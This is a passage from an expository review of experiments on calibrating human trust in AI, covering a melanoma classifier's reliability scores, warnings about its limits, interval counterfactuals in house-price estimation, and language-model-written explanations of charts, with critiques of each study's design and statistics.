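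But better calibration did not make people's decisions more accurate. Zhang and colleagues suggest this was because people tended to struggle with the same cases as the AI. Suppose an AI is right in 60% of its low-confidence cases and a person working alone would get 55% of them right. If she ignores the AI in those cases, she will make about five more mistakes in every hundred than if she followed it, even though her doubts are justified. Ma and colleagues (2023) therefore argue in *Who Should I Trust: AI or Myself?* that people need to know how likely they are to be right as well as how likely the AI is.

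An experienced doctor may have an advantage over a sepsis policy where data are scarce, because she can examine the patient. But a deep Q-network's values don't show how much data supports them, so they can't be used to measure confidence.

Developers could instead show how closely the patient resembles the training data. The skin-cancer system used in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (Ventura, Katzke and colleagues, 2026) had a reliability score of this kind. It gave one lesion 98 out of 100 for likely melanoma but only 11 for reliability, because the image was unlike its training images. Developers could produce a similar score for a sepsis network even if nobody knew the right dose. But the score would not detect confounding, which can occur even with plenty of data.

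### Disclosing known limits

Ventura and colleagues tested whether telling people about a system's limits would make their trust match its performance. They registered their hypotheses in advance and recruited 418 people in Britain, without requiring medical training. Everyone saw 15 skin lesions, each with a melanoma score, a reliability score and a heat map. For each lesion, participants rated from 0 to 100 how much they trusted the prediction, how trustworthy it was and how accurate they thought it was.

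The groups differed in what they learned beforehand. One group saw no example predictions. Three groups each saw two examples, either both confident, both unconfident, or one of each. The last group saw one of each and also learned that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening a photo could greatly change the prediction, even though the lesion was the same.

Surprisingly, people who were warned that a slightly blurred photo can change a diagnosis trusted the predictions more than people who saw no examples, with average ratings of 73 and 67. Perhaps they took the researchers' openness as a sign of competence. The warning itself may also have had little effect, since the group that saw the same kinds of examples without it averaged 71, which was not significantly different from 73.

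Higher trust could still have been better calibrated if a rating of 67 was too low for the accuracy of the predictions people saw. Ventura and colleagues compared the ratings with six measures of the system's performance. On three measures, calibration differed significantly between the group that learned about the weakness and the group that saw no examples. The researchers call these differences inconsistent and their hypothesis only partly confirmed. Differences between groups on a general questionnaire about trust in the system disappeared after the researchers adjusted for how trusting people had been at the start.

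Calibration did not improve over the 15 cases. But the participants, like doctors on a sepsis ward, never found out which predictions were right, so they had little to learn from. Ventura and colleagues cite earlier research in which people's trust and reliance often depended more on the accuracy they observed than on the accuracy researchers reported to them.

Each participant saw one of five sets of lesions, and the AI did better on some sets than others. The set explained about 31% of the variation in how well people's ratings matched the AI's performance, far more than the information they received beforehand did. Ventura and colleagues take this as a sign that people noticed differences in quality. But part of the effect is probably arithmetic. A person who rated every prediction 70 would be 10 points off with a set on which the AI was 60% accurate and 20 points off with one on which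 it was 90% accurate. The set would then explain much of the variation even though the person had noticed nothing. The ratings themselves are a better guide to what people noticed, and the set explained only about 6% of the variation in them.

Participants were also not asked to accept or reject a prediction, so the experiment can show whether a warning changes how people rate a system, but not whether they would ignore its advice about a blurred photo.

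### Newer kinds of explanation

Two other experiments from 2026 tested new forms of explanation, one by observing choices and the other by collecting ratings. Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Understanding and Trust in AI*, studied counterfactuals that give a range instead of a single value. For example, an interval counterfactual might state that the AI would have valued a house €50,000 lower if its living area had been 80 to 90 square metres, where an ordinary one would give only 85. The team includes Festor and Faisal, who worked on the simulated intensive care ward.

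The 236 participants estimated Dutch house prices. They saw either no explanations, SHAP scores, ordinary counterfactuals or interval counterfactuals. In the first 20 trials they saw the AI's estimate before giving their own, and those with interval counterfactuals made significantly smaller errors than those without explanations. The other two kinds of explanation had no significant effect. But errors did not differ significantly between the three kinds, so Röber and colleagues overstate the result when they call interval explanations clearly superior to the other two.

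In the next 20 trials, people had to predict both the price and the AI's estimate before seeing either, and none of the explanations helped. People shown interval counterfactuals had apparently learned to make better use of an estimate they could see without learning much about how the AI arrived at it.

The last 30 trials measured reliance by having people choose, for each house, whether to estimate the price themselves or let the AI do it. Accurate estimates improved their chance of winning £50. When people saw all ten facts about the house, the odds that a given person would choose the AI were about 54 times as high with interval counterfactuals as with no explanation. Someone who would choose the AI half the time without an explanation would therefore choose it 98% of the time with interval counterfactuals, although the difference between group averages would be smaller. When the researchers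 hid three of the ten facts, people in every group usually chose the AI, and the explanations made no significant difference.

The experiment shows that an explanation can make people more willing to delegate to an AI. Relying on the AI more was probably sensible here, because people tended to make larger errors when they estimated house prices themselves. But Röber and colleagues used the same AI throughout, so they could not test whether people would have relied less on a worse one. They acknowledge that a test of calibration would have to vary the AI's accuracy. People also chose whether to delegate before seeing the AI's estimate for that house, so they could not reject an absurd one.

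Truss and colleagues tested whether a language model could make existing explanations easier to understand. They showed 128 people seven charts, including SHAP scores for a patient's risk of death and a heat map of a faulty circuit board. Everyone saw each chart by itself and with a text written by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. On five-point scales, adding the text raised people's agreement that they understood the model from 3.61 to 3.96 and that they trusted its prediction from 3.76 to 4.01. Ratings rose more among people who rarely used explanation tools.

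Nearly all of the rise in trust went along with a rise in the feeling of understanding, but nobody tested whether people actually understood more. Truss and colleagues point out that a logical-sounding text could produce the same result by creating an illusion of understanding. Adding the text increased the time people spent on a page by only about 5%, a difference that could be due to chance. The text may have saved them time on the chart, or many of them may have skimmed the text.

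The texts also did more than explain the charts. The researchers had told the language model to support the idea of people and AI working together and to mention any relevant improvements in accuracy, so the text for the circuit board included the large gains from the factory experiment by Senoner and colleagues. Trust rose most for this chart and one other. Learning that heat maps helped inspectors find more defects gives readers a reason to trust the system that doesn't depend on understanding the heat map in front of them.

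None of the participants had to act on a prediction, so the experiment can't show whether the texts would lead people to follow wrong ones. Earlier work described by Truss and colleagues gives some reason to worry. People who received correct advice with incorrect explanations picked up faulty reasoning from the explanations and kept using it after they had stopped working with the AI. A doctor could similarly follow a sound recommendation, believe the wrong reason for it, and later apply that reason to another patient without AI advice.
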